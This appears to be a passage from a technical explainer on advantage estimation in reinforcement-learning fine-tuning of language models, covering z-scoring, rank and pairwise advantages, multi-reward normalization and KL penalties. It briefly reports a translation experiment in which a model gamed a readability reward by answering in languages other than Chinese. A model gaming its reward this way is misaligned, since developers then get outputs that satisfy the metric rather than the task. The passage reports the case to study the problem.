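Z-scoring also cancels a wider class of changes when the rewards for a prompt take only two values, as with a checker that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A strictly increasing map sends these to two new values in the same order, and a positive affine map can always do the same. So on these rewards every strictly increasing map is equivalent to a positive affine map, and z-scoring cancels it at any group size. Scoring answers as 0 and 1, −1 and 1, or 0 and 100 gives the same advantages.

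If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, these advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} \ \text{ for a right answer and } \ -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} \ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

Once answers can earn partial credit, the z-scored advantage depends on how much credit they get. Take a group with one wrong answer at 0, one right answer at 1 and one partly right answer in between. The partly right answer's z-score is −0.48 if partial credit is worth 0.1 and +0.48 if it is worth 0.9. The answers rank in the same order either way, but the developer's choice of value determines whether training encourages partly right answers in such a group.

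### The discarded scale weighted the prompts

Z-scoring removes the extra weight that leave-one-out advantages give to prompts whose rewards are far apart. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about very large photos by zooming in, notes that the squared z-scores in a group average 1 unless all its rewards are equal. This average is the same whether the rewards span 3 points or 0.003.

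Right-or-wrong rewards make the effect easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The expected reward is then $p$, and the leave-one-out update averages $\nabla p$, its gradient. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In very large groups, the group's own standard deviation approaches this value, so the z-scored update averages

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

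The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is the prompt's weight. It is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. Relative to leave-one-out, prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves therefore count about five times as much as prompts that it solves half the time.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify the objective that belongs to this update. The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the update follows the gradient of

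$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p},$$

averaged over prompts, where leave-one-out training follows the average of $p$. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% improves the arcsine objective by 0.083, and raising another's from 50% to 51% improves it by 0.020. The average success rate gains the same from both. The result assumes rewards of 0 and 1, responses sampled from the current policy, no stabilizing constant in the denominator, and the policy's true mean and standard deviation in place of the group's.

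Other ways of scaling the advantages correspond to other objectives. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation leads approximately to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with a weight of 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.01$. The resulting advantages are not invariant to scale, because doubling the rewards would halve them. Davis and Recht stress that all these objectives increase with $p$. For a single prompt they have the same optimum, and a policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximize all of them at once. The choice matters when improving on one prompt worsens performance on another, or when training stops before reaching the optimum.

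Extreme weights also weaken a theoretical guarantee. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a lower bound on how much a GRPO update improves the expected reward on a prompt, for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is the new policy's expected advantage minus a penalty for how far its response probabilities have moved. The penalty's coefficient is $2(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The coefficient is 2 at $p = 0.5$, about 18 at $p = 0.01$, and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The theorem therefore guarantees little on such extreme prompts unless the policy barely moves, though a loose bound doesn't prove that training goes wrong there.

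### How strong the reweighting is in real groups

The arcsine objective describes very large groups. With eight responses to a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, most groups contain no right answer and contribute nothing. The exact weight follows from the advantages for $k$ right answers. The log-probability gradient of a right answer averages $\nabla p / p$, and that of a wrong answer averages $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. A group with $k$ right answers therefore contributes, on average,

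$$\frac{k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\,\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{G-k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p,$$

where $s = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ is the group's standard deviation. Averaging over groups gives the prompt a weight of $\mathbb{E}[s]/(p(1-p))$, which agrees with the finite-group formula of Davis and Recht.

| Group size | Weight at $p = 0.01$ | Weight at $p = 0.5$ | Ratio |
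|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.61 | 1.86 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 6.74 | 1.98 | 3.4 |
| Very large | 10.05 | 2.00 | 5.0 |

In groups of eight, z-scoring thus weights the hard prompt only 1.4 times as heavily, rather than 5 times. However small $p$ is, the weight stays below $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for eight responses.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their formula, the weight near $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ grows like

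$$\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G\,p(1-p)},$$

which has no upper limit. They average only over mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong answer. At $p = 0.01$, only 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed, and dividing 2.61 by this fraction gives a weight of about 34.

The conditional average applies to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Most of the increase comes from restricting the average to mixed groups rather than from z-scoring. This restriction also raises the weight of leave-one-out advantages, from 1 to about 13, because they too are zero in groups that aren't mixed. On the same groups, the z-scored update is still 2.6 times the leave-one-out update. Discarding groups and dividing by the standard deviation both favour very hard and very easy prompts, and in small groups discarding has the larger effect.

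### A tiny cost among correct answers

Removing the scale can turn a minor preference into a strong training signal. Lin and colleagues consider an agent whose reward is 1 for a right answer minus a small cost for each extra zoom into the photo. Suppose that all 12 responses in a group are right and one of them has an extra cost $\epsilon$. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The mean is $1 - \epsilon/12$, so the costly response lies $11\epsilon/12$ below it and the others lie $\epsilon/12$ above it.
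2. The standard deviation is $\epsilon\sqrt{11}/12$.
3. The costly response's z-score is $-\sqrt{11} \approx -3.32$, and each of the others has $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$.

The penalty $\epsilon$ cancels, so the z-score is −3.32 whether the extra zoom lowers the reward by 0.1 or 0.0001. With the sample standard deviation it is −3.18, and the stabilizing constant in real implementations weakens the effect when the penalty is tiny. A wrong answer has a z-score of −1 in a group where half the answers are right and all penalties are equal, so the z-score discourages the extra zoom more than three times as strongly.

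Within this group, changing the zoom penalty from 0.1 to 0.0001 is a positive affine map of the rewards, so an estimator that ignores all such maps gives the same advantages under both penalties. Lowering the penalty for an agent that has become too reluctant to zoom therefore has no effect in groups where every answer is right.

Leave-one-out advantages stay proportional to differences in reward. With a penalty of 0.01, the penalized response has an advantage of −0.01, while a wrong answer in the group where half the answers are right has an advantage of −0.55.

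### One scale for the whole batch

Developers can make the size of the update independent of the reward's units by dividing by one number for the whole batch instead of one for each group. Lin and colleagues do this in their training method, CrossRPO. They ask the agent the same question about several versions of a photo that differ only in the detail that determines the answer. Each version has its own group. CrossRPO multiplies all the leave-one-out advantages in a group by a common factor, which is larger when the agent answers the other versions correctly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this factor, so CrossRPO divides every advantage by the root mean square of all the advantages in the batch.

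For leave-one-out advantages scaled in this way, per-prompt shifts still cancel because each reward is compared with others in its own group. A rescaling cancels only if it uses the same factor for every prompt whose rewards are not all equal. Multiplying the rewards for each prompt $p$ by $a_p$ also multiplies that prompt's advantages by $a_p$. The batch scale then divides all advantages by the same number, so the ratio of an advantage on prompt $p$ to one on prompt $q$ is still multiplied by $a_p/a_q$.

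In the earlier batch with a summary prompt and a poem prompt, each with the five rewards of the running example, the best summary and the best poem both have a batch-scaled advantage of 1.91. If the poems' rewards double, the best poem's advantage rises to 2.42 and the best summary's falls to 1.21, so the poems now count twice as much as the summaries in the policy update. With z-scores, both advantages would be 1.71 before and after the doubling.

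## Which changes does a rank or pairwise advantage ignore?

In groups of two, z-scored advantages depend only on which reward is higher. Rank advantages have this property in groups of any size. GOPO, the version by Choi and colleagues, uses only the ranks of the rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{rank}} = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1},$$

where $\rho_i$ is 1 for the highest reward and $G$ for the lowest. A strictly increasing map, such as cubing, changes no rank and therefore no advantage, even if each prompt has its own map.

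### A rank is a count of wins and losses

Suppose that no two rewards in the group are equal. Then $G - \rho_i$ responses have a lower reward than response $i$, and $\rho_i - 1$ have a higher one. Let $\operatorname{sign}(d)$ be 1 for positive $d$, −1 for negative $d$ and 0 for zero. Adding up the signs of the response's differences from the others gives wins minus losses:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{sign}(r_i - r_j) = (G - \rho_i) - (\rho_i - 1) = G + 1 - 2\rho_i .$$

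Dividing by $G-1$ gives the average sign, and doubling that gives GOPO's formula:

$$\frac{2}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{sign}(r_i - r_j) = \frac{2(G-1) - 4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1} = A_i^{\text{rank}} .$$

In the running example, the first response has three wins and one loss, so its average sign is 0.5 and its rank advantage is 1.

### Three kinds of pairwise advantage

Leave-one-out advantages and average signs are both cases of a more general formula,

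$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} h(r_i - r_j),$$

where $h$ determines how much a difference in reward counts. Leave-one-out uses the raw difference, $h(d) = d$. Another choice is $h(d) = \sigma(d) - \tfrac12$, where $\sigma(d)$ is the logistic function. This is the probability of winning a comparison in the Bradley-Terry model, minus the one half that an even match would give. The third choice is $h(d) = \operatorname{sign}(d)$.

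A shift cancels in all three because they use only differences. To see what else cancels, we can consider a group with one copy of response $y_1$ and $G-1$ copies of response $y_2$, which the policy can produce because it samples independently. The advantage of $y_1$ is then $h(r_1 - r_2)$, and any change of reward in the invariance class must preserve this number.

If $h$ is the raw difference or the logistic function, it takes a different value for every $d$, so $h(r_1 - r_2)$ determines $r_1 - r_2$. The change must then preserve every difference between rewards, so it is a shift. If $h$ is the sign, $h(r_1 - r_2)$ depends only on which reward is higher, or whether they are equal. The invariance class of average signs is therefore exactly the set of strictly increasing maps.

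Win probabilities ignore no more changes of reward than raw differences do. They can't exceed 1 however large the rewards are, but they still depend on the reward's scale, as the example shows.

| Response | Reward | Average difference | Average win probability | Average win probability, rewards doubled | Average sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.375 | 0.469 | 0.513 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.75 | 0.206 | 0.090 | −1 |
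| 3 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.625 | 0.420 | 0.428 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.445 | 0.471 | 0 |

The advantage is the average win probability minus one half. The first response's advantage is therefore slightly negative, but doubling every reward makes it positive. Multiplying the rewards by larger and larger numbers pushes each win probability toward 0 or 1, so the advantages approach half the average signs. When the rewards are very small, $\sigma(d) - \tfrac12$ is close to $d/4$, so the advantages are close to a quarter of the leave-one-out values. The scale of the reward model therefore determines whether this estimator behaves more like leave-one-out or ranks.

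Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, train with PPO and compare each response with a single reference answer rather than a group. When the judge is an ordinary reward model, their reward is $\sigma(r_y - r_{y^*})$, where $r_y$ and $r_{y^*}$ are the model's scores for the response and the reference answer. A per-prompt shift changes both scores equally, so it cancels before the reward reaches PPO's critic. This avoids the lack of invariance that Wu and colleagues proved for PPO.

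Win probability still depends on the scale of the reward. Moving from level with the reference to one unit ahead raises a response's win probability by 0.23, but moving from five units ahead to six raises it by only 0.004. Xu and colleagues consider this flattening useful because it leaves little incentive to over-optimize responses that already win easily. The units of the reward determine how early the flattening begins.

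### Judges that compare responses directly

The main method of Xu and colleagues compares responses directly, without scores. A language model reads the prompt and both responses and answers yes or no to whether one is better than the other. Such judges often favour a response for its position in the text, so the method averages the judge's probabilities over both orders. Two identical responses then have a win probability of exactly 0.5.

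A pairwise advantage can use these probabilities in place of $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. But a direct judge may be intransitive and prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward produces these preferences, because it would need $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. We can then only consider changes to the judge's probabilities, since there is no reward to transform. An advantage that averages signs ignores any change that keeps each probability on the same side of one half, or exactly at one half. An advantage that averages probabilities ignores no change, as we can see from the same group of one response and $G-1$ copies of another.

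Suppose an intransitive judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a group of all three, each response wins once and loses once, so each has an average sign of zero. In a group of only A and B, A's average sign is 1 and B's is −1. Adding C therefore removes the difference between A's and B's advantages. If responses are compared by reward instead, the other members of a group can change the size and even the sign of an advantage, but they can't give a worse response the same advantage as a better one.

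*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that takes a list of responses and outputs their order. A single ordering can't contain a cycle, but the model may order the same two responses differently when the rest of the list changes.

### Equal rewards

GOPO's formula needs a different rank for every response, and Choi and colleagues give no rule for ties. An ordinary sorting routine still puts equal rewards in some order, such as the order in which the responses were stored. Five responses with identical rewards would then get advantages of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the update would encourage some and discourage others for no reason. The average sign counts a tie as zero, so it gives all five an advantage of zero.

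The same problem affects right-or-wrong rewards, where ties are normal. In a group with two right answers and three wrong ones, sorting assigns advantages of 2 and 1 to the right answers and 0, −1 and −2 to the wrong ones. If ties count as zero, a right answer has three wins and a tie, so its doubled average sign is 1.5. A wrong answer has two losses and two ties, which gives −1. Averaging the sorted advantages within each tie gives the same values, so breaking ties at random would give the correct advantages on average but add noise to every step.

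When rewards are 0 or 1, the difference between any two is −1, 0 or 1, which equals its own sign. Averaging the signs therefore gives the same result as averaging the differences, so the average-sign advantage equals the leave-one-out advantage (GOPO's scale doubles it). If the checker returned −1 and 1 instead, the leave-one-out advantages would double, but the average signs would stay the same.

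This equality also shows that two estimators can ignore the same changes of reward and still give different advantages. When rewards take two values, z-scores and average signs both ignore every strictly increasing map. But in a group of eight, a right answer has a z-score of 2.65 and an average sign of 1 if it is the only right one, and a z-score of 1 and an average sign of 0.57 if four are right. Average signs weight prompts as leave-one-out does on 0/1 rewards, so they don't add z-scoring's extra weight for prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

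### The chance of beating another sample

Leave-one-out training follows the gradient of expected reward. Average signs have a different objective. Fix a response $y$ and let $Y'$ be another response that the current policy might give to the same prompt. Each of the other responses in the group is such a sample, so the expected average sign of $y$ is

$$w(y) = P\big(r(Y') < r(y)\big) - P\big(r(Y') > r(y)\big).$$

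This is the probability that $y$ beats another sample minus the probability that it loses to one. The expected update is $\mathbb{E}\big[w(Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x)\big]$, which is the gradient of

$$J(\theta) = P\big(r(Y) > r(Y')\big) - P\big(r(Y) < r(Y')\big), \qquad Y \sim \pi_\theta,\quad Y' \sim \pi_{\text{old}},$$

at the point where $\pi_\theta$ still equals the sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. GOPO follows twice this gradient if ties count as zero. The group size affects the noise in the update but not its expected value. Vojnovic and Yun found the same objective for z-scored groups of two, but larger z-scored groups have a different one.

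Only $Y$ depends on $\theta$ here, while $Y'$ comes from an opponent that stays fixed during each step. If both came from the policy being trained, $J$ would always be zero, because a policy wins against itself as often as it loses. After each step, the new policy becomes the opponent, so the objective changes during training.

Suppose that the policy can give only the five responses of the running example. Let $q$ be the probability of the third, with a reward of 3.0, and let the other four share the rest equally. The first response beats three of those four and loses to the third, so

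$$w(y_1) = \tfrac34(1-q) - q,$$

which is positive as long as $q$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. Training on average signs therefore encourages the first response at the start, when $q$ is 20%, and discourages it once the third response has become common. Training on expected reward makes this switch at about 11%, where the mean reward passes 0.1. Both objectives favour the third response most throughout, and a policy that always gives it is optimal for both. They differ over what happens to the other responses on the way there.

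### A gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 2.9

The pairwise form of the update makes the cost of ranks easy to calculate. With $s_i$ again the log-probability gradient of response $i$, the rank update is

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i^{\text{rank}} s_i = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(r_i - r_j)\,(s_i - s_j).$$

The leave-one-out update weights $(s_i - s_j)$ by half the difference in reward between the two responses. The pair of the third and first responses, with a gap of 2.9, therefore counts 29 times as much as the pair of the first and fifth, with a gap of 0.1. The rank update weights both pairs equally.

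The five responses form ten pairs, and the gaps between their rewards add up to 16.4. The reward model scored three of the responses nearly the same, at 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1. The three pairs among them contribute 0.4 of the total, or 2.4%, but with ranks, 30% of the pairwise terms depend on the order of these three responses.

Choi and colleagues intend this effect, because they want to amplify small but reliable differences. But ranks don't show which small differences are reliable. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train small models to imitate larger ones, using rewards from a learned critic. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, they calculate that if each reward may be wrong by up to $\eta$, the order is certain to stay the same only if the smallest nonzero gap between rewards is larger than $2\eta$.

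The smallest gap in the example is 0.1, so errors below 0.05 don't change the ranks. But if the first response's reward is 0.06 too low and the fifth's is 0.06 too high, the two responses swap places, and the first response's rank advantage drops from 1 to 0. Its leave-one-out advantage changes only from −0.375 to −0.45.

By contrast, a large error in a single reward can leave the ranks unchanged while greatly changing the leave-one-out advantages. If the top reward came out as 30 instead of 3.0, the ranks would stay the same, but the first response's leave-one-out advantage would fall to about −7.1. Ranks therefore protect against a reward that is far too high for a response that was already the best, but they offer little protection against small errors among responses of similar quality.

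Cui and colleagues tried ranks in their method but preferred a transformation that takes the sizes of the gaps between rewards into account. They z-score the rewards, raise the absolute value of each z-score to the power 1.5 while keeping its sign, and z-score the results. This transformation preserves the order of the rewards. The first z-scoring cancels shifts and positive rescalings, but cubing the rewards generally changes the advantages, even though cubing also preserves the order.

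### The same idea in evolution strategies

Rank advantages come from an older field, evolution strategies, which look for good solutions to numerical problems by sampling candidates from a probability distribution, scoring them and moving the distribution toward the better ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) starts from the average of each candidate's score times its log-probability gradient, which has the same form as a policy update with raw rewards. It then applies "fitness shaping", which replaces the scores with values based on rank, so that order-preserving changes of the scores have no effect. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) adds that without this step, a few extreme scores can distort the gradient and make the search settle too early. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also uses only the ranking of the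 candidates. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) contrasts it with a related method that ignores only positive affine maps of the scores, as z-scored advantages do.

Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, build the invariance into the objective by replacing a candidate's score with a function of its quantile, the share of the current distribution that scores lower. Average signs are a simple case when rewards have no ties, since $w(y)$ is then twice the quantile of $y$, minus 1. Ollivier and colleagues value the invariance because an algorithm that minimizes one function well then does equally well on many others, such as its cube or cube root. *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes GRPO-style advantages from ranks and cites this framework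 as the justification.

### Other ways to score a rank

Any function of the rank ignores strictly increasing maps, so researchers can choose the spacing for other reasons. For open-ended tasks, Niu and colleagues' method RLRR (Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards) replaces the reward with

$$\frac{G - \rho_i}{G - 1},$$

which runs evenly from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. This equals GOPO's advantage plus 2, divided by 4. GRPO then centres these values and, in its standard form, divides them by their standard deviation, so the result is GOPO's advantage times a constant that depends only on the group size. The constant affects the size of the update. Choi and colleagues calculate that the mean squared GOPO advantage is $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$, while for z-scores it is 1. In groups of eight, GOPO's advantages are therefore about 31% larger on average (as a root mean square).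 Replacing z-scores with GOPO at the same learning rate changes the typical step size as well as the invariance.

*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks responses by quality, spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to 1, adds a reward for following the required format, and z-scores the sum. Because it ranks before adding the format reward, no strictly increasing map of a quality score would change the result. If it instead added the format reward to the raw scores and ranked the totals, even doubling the raw scores could change the order. For example, a response with a score of 0.1 and no format reward would rank below one with a score of 0.0 and a format reward of 0.15, but above it if the scores were doubled.

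Two methods for vision-language models space the advantages like samples from a normal distribution. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVLThinkerV2*, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, both use

$$A_i = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k_i - \frac12}{G}\right),$$

where $k_i$ is the rank counted from the lowest reward and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point of the standard normal distribution. Tied responses share the average of their values. In a group of five without ties, the advantages are 1.28, 0.52, 0, −0.52 and −1.28, so the best response is further from the second than the second is from the third. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the largest advantage, which for groups of eight is 1.53, compared with 2.65 for z-scores. For groups of 256 the limits are 2.89 and 15.97.

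Both methods aim to give tasks with very different rewards, such as right-or-wrong mathematics and graded object detection, equal influence on training. Chen and colleagues prove that the advantages have the same distribution for every task if the rewards are continuous and the method uses the exact reward distribution instead of a finite group. Right-or-wrong rewards aren't continuous. In a group of eight, their mean squared advantage is 0.34 with one right answer and 0.59 with four, whereas z-scoring would make both 1.

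The invariance also depends on which rewards are ranked together. Hu and colleagues describe ranking the rewards of a task. If those rewards come from several prompts, the method ignores a strictly increasing map applied to all of them, but not a separate map for each prompt. In the earlier batch, adding 5 to the summaries' rewards and subtracting 2 from the poems' puts the worst summary above the best poem.

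For tasks with a checker, RLRR keeps the right-or-wrong score and adds a bonus for rank:

$$s_i = s_i^{\text{rule}} + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{G}{\rho_i} - 1\right).$$

The ranking puts right answers above wrong ones, then shorter right answers above longer ones, with length measured in coarse steps. It breaks the remaining ties by the reward model's score, so applying a strictly increasing function to those scores doesn't change the ranking. In a group of eight, the bonus is $1.00\tau$ for the best response, $0.99\tau$ for the second and $0.76\tau$ for the fourth, so it hardly distinguishes the top two.

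The coefficient $\tau$ is supposed to keep the bonus small compared with the reward for correctness. But if all eight answers are right, z-scoring cancels $\tau$, as it cancels the zoom penalty, and the lowest-ranked answer gets an advantage of −1.58 however small $\tau$ is. Niu and colleagues limit such penalties by clipping the advantage, with a lower bound for right answers and an upper bound for wrong ones.

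## Do the invariances survive the rest of training?

The invariances described so far hold for a plain training step, in which rewards affect the update only through the advantages. Later steps that don't use the rewards, such as averaging over tokens, can't break them. But training runs also add several rewards together, clip rewards and penalize the policy for moving too far. These steps can break an invariance because they work in fixed reward units, either before the estimator or as a separate term in the loss.

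### Sums of rewards

Developers often score a response on several qualities, such as accuracy and readability, and add up the scores. Z-scoring the total cancels a rescaling of the total, but not a rescaling of one component. Suppose response A scores 1 and 0.2 on two components, and response B scores 0 and 0.6. The totals are 1.2 and 0.6, so A ranks higher. If the second component is multiplied by ten, the totals become 3 and 6, and B ranks higher. The order reverses once the factor exceeds 2.5, because B's lead of 0.4 in the second component then outweighs A's lead of 1 in the first. Leave-one-out and rank-based advantages reverse at the same point because they compare the same totals.

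*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each reward component influences the advantages. For uncorrelated components and very large groups, the correlation between a component and the z-scored advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first component has little influence on training. Mean-centred advantages have the same correlations, so leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't remove the imbalance, which comes from summing the components.

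Their method, MO-GRPO, z-scores each component within the group and then adds the results. With $r_{k,i}$ for component $k$ of response $i$, and $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ for the component's group mean and standard deviation,

$$A_i^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{k} \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{s_k} .$$

Two propositions compare MO-GRPO with GRPO. The first is that MO-GRPO keeps the responses in the same order after any positive affine map of each component, $a_k r_k + b_k$, even if the maps differ. In fact, the advantages themselves stay the same, because the proof shows that each component's z-score does. The second is that these maps can change the order under GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Its proof uses two responses that each score higher than the other on one component, as A and B do.

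MO-GRPO gives A and B the same advantage. A's z-scores are 1 and −1, B's are −1 and 1, and both sums are zero. In a group of two, the method counts how many components favour each response, so two components that disagree always produce a tie. This is a drawback of the invariance. If a developer multiplies the second component by ten because it matters more, the normalization cancels the factor and the tie remains. One standard deviation of any component always counts as much as one standard deviation of any other. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when, say, safety matters more than style, and they suggest applying weights after the normalization.

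In larger groups, the standard deviations also depend on the other responses, so a third response can decide which of A and B is better:

- If the third response scores (0.5, 3), the second component varies widely, a lead of 0.4 in it counts for little, and A's advantage is 2.13 higher than B's.
- If the third response scores (5, 0.4), the first component varies widely instead, and B's advantage is 1.99 higher than A's.

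With GRPO on the original totals, A beats B in both groups.

The experiments suggest that setting a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. In one, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more, and the model learned to raise it by writing in languages other than Chinese. The share of such outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. A large penalty for these outputs reduced the share to about 1% with all three methods. For translation into Japanese, they also tried normalizing each reward with a mean and standard deviation estimated once, before training. This also prevented the problem, but scores were slightly worse than with MO-GRPO.

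Another experiment resembles the tie between A and B. It combined a reward model that favours long answers with a length score that penalises them. Dr. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's reward-model score from 5.55 to 6.24 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.34. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two equally important rewards, but a developer who cared more about the reward-model score would disagree.

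### GDPO and CorrGRPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also z-scores each component separately. It then multiplies the z-scores by the developer's weights, adds them and divides by the standard deviation of these sums over the whole batch. The division keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. A separate affine map of each component leaves the z-scores unchanged, and therefore everything computed from them, so GDPO ignores the same maps as MO-GRPO while still allowing unequal weights.

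Liu and colleagues object that z-scoring the total loses information. Suppose a group has two responses, scored by two right-or-wrong rewards, and the first response has a total of 0. The z-scores are the same whether the second has a total of 1 or 2, whereas GDPO's advantage before the batch step is twice as large when the total is 2. With two equally weighted components, however, GDPO can't separate responses whose totals are all equal. If every total is $c$, the second component is $c$ minus the first, so its z-scores are the negatives of the first component's and the summed advantages are all zero. This happens in an example that Liu and colleagues give of a difference that GDPO preserves, where three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other.

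Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO, 76.3% with GRPO and 0% with mean-centred advantages. The difference in reward range alone can't explain the 0%, because GRPO used the same total rewards and differs from mean-centring only in how it weights prompts. One possible explanation is that when all responses to a prompt are equally correct, z-scoring scales the remaining differences in format up to a standard deviation of 1, while mean-centring leaves them small.

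Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the developer's weights and change only the denominator. With $R_i$ for the total reward of response $i$ and $\rho_{kl}$ for the correlation between components $k$ and $l$ within the group, their advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{Corr}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two rewards largely measure the same thing, their correlation enlarges the denominator and shrinks the update. Correlations have no units, so doubling every component doubles the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. CorrGRPO therefore ignores shifts but, unlike GRPO, doesn't ignore a rescaling of the total.

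The denominator can also be close to zero. In a group of two, components that disagree have a correlation of −1, so the four entries of the correlation matrix (1, 1, −1 and −1) add up to zero. This leaves only the constant of $10^{-6}$ that the published code adds inside the square root, so the denominator is 0.001. The table compares A's advantage under each method. B's advantage is always the negative of A's.

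| Method | Original scores | Second component × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on the total | 0.6 | −3 |
| Z-score of the total | 1 | −1 |
| Average sign of the total | 1 | −1 |
| MO-GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| CorrGRPO | 300 | −1,500 |

Larger groups and more components make such an exact cancellation less likely. Hu, Jing and colleagues report that a 7B model trained with CorrGRPO on seven rewards for writing code solved 24.1% of 228 held-out programming problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. They also prove that, apart from any KL penalty, CorrGRPO's gradient for a single prompt is GRPO's multiplied by a positive number. Both methods therefore favour the same responses, so the improvement over GRPO must come from the weighting of prompts or the size of the steps.

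### A KL penalty in the loss

Many training runs penalize the policy for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, the leave-one-out update follows the gradient of expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Multiplying the rewards by $a$ gives

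$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = a\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

which has the same optimum as the original rewards with a coefficient of $\beta/a$. Doubling the rewards thus halves the effective penalty. For the same reason, switching from leave-one-out to mean-centred advantages strengthens the penalty by 14% in groups of eight and doubles it in groups of two. Without a penalty, the learning rate could absorb that factor.

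Z-scored and rank advantages are the same before and after the rescaling, and the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so the optimum doesn't move. Vojnovic and Yun derive the policy at which training comes to rest. With $\bar A(y)$ for the expected advantage of response $y$, any response that the policy still gives satisfies

$$\pi(y)\left(1 - \frac{\bar A(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) .$$

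(This holds for the penalty in GRPO. Its gradient at that point equals the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses.) The reward enters only through $\bar A(y)/\beta$.

The table shows how often the trained policy gives the better answer to a prompt with two possible answers that the reference policy gives equally often. Here $\beta$ is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, at the time of their paper. The values in the last two columns come from their formulas, and the leave-one-out values follow from the same equation.

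| Reward gap | Leave-one-out | Average sign | Z-scored, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 83.9% | 98.0% | 99.96% |
| 0.01 | 56.2% | 98.0% | 99.96% |

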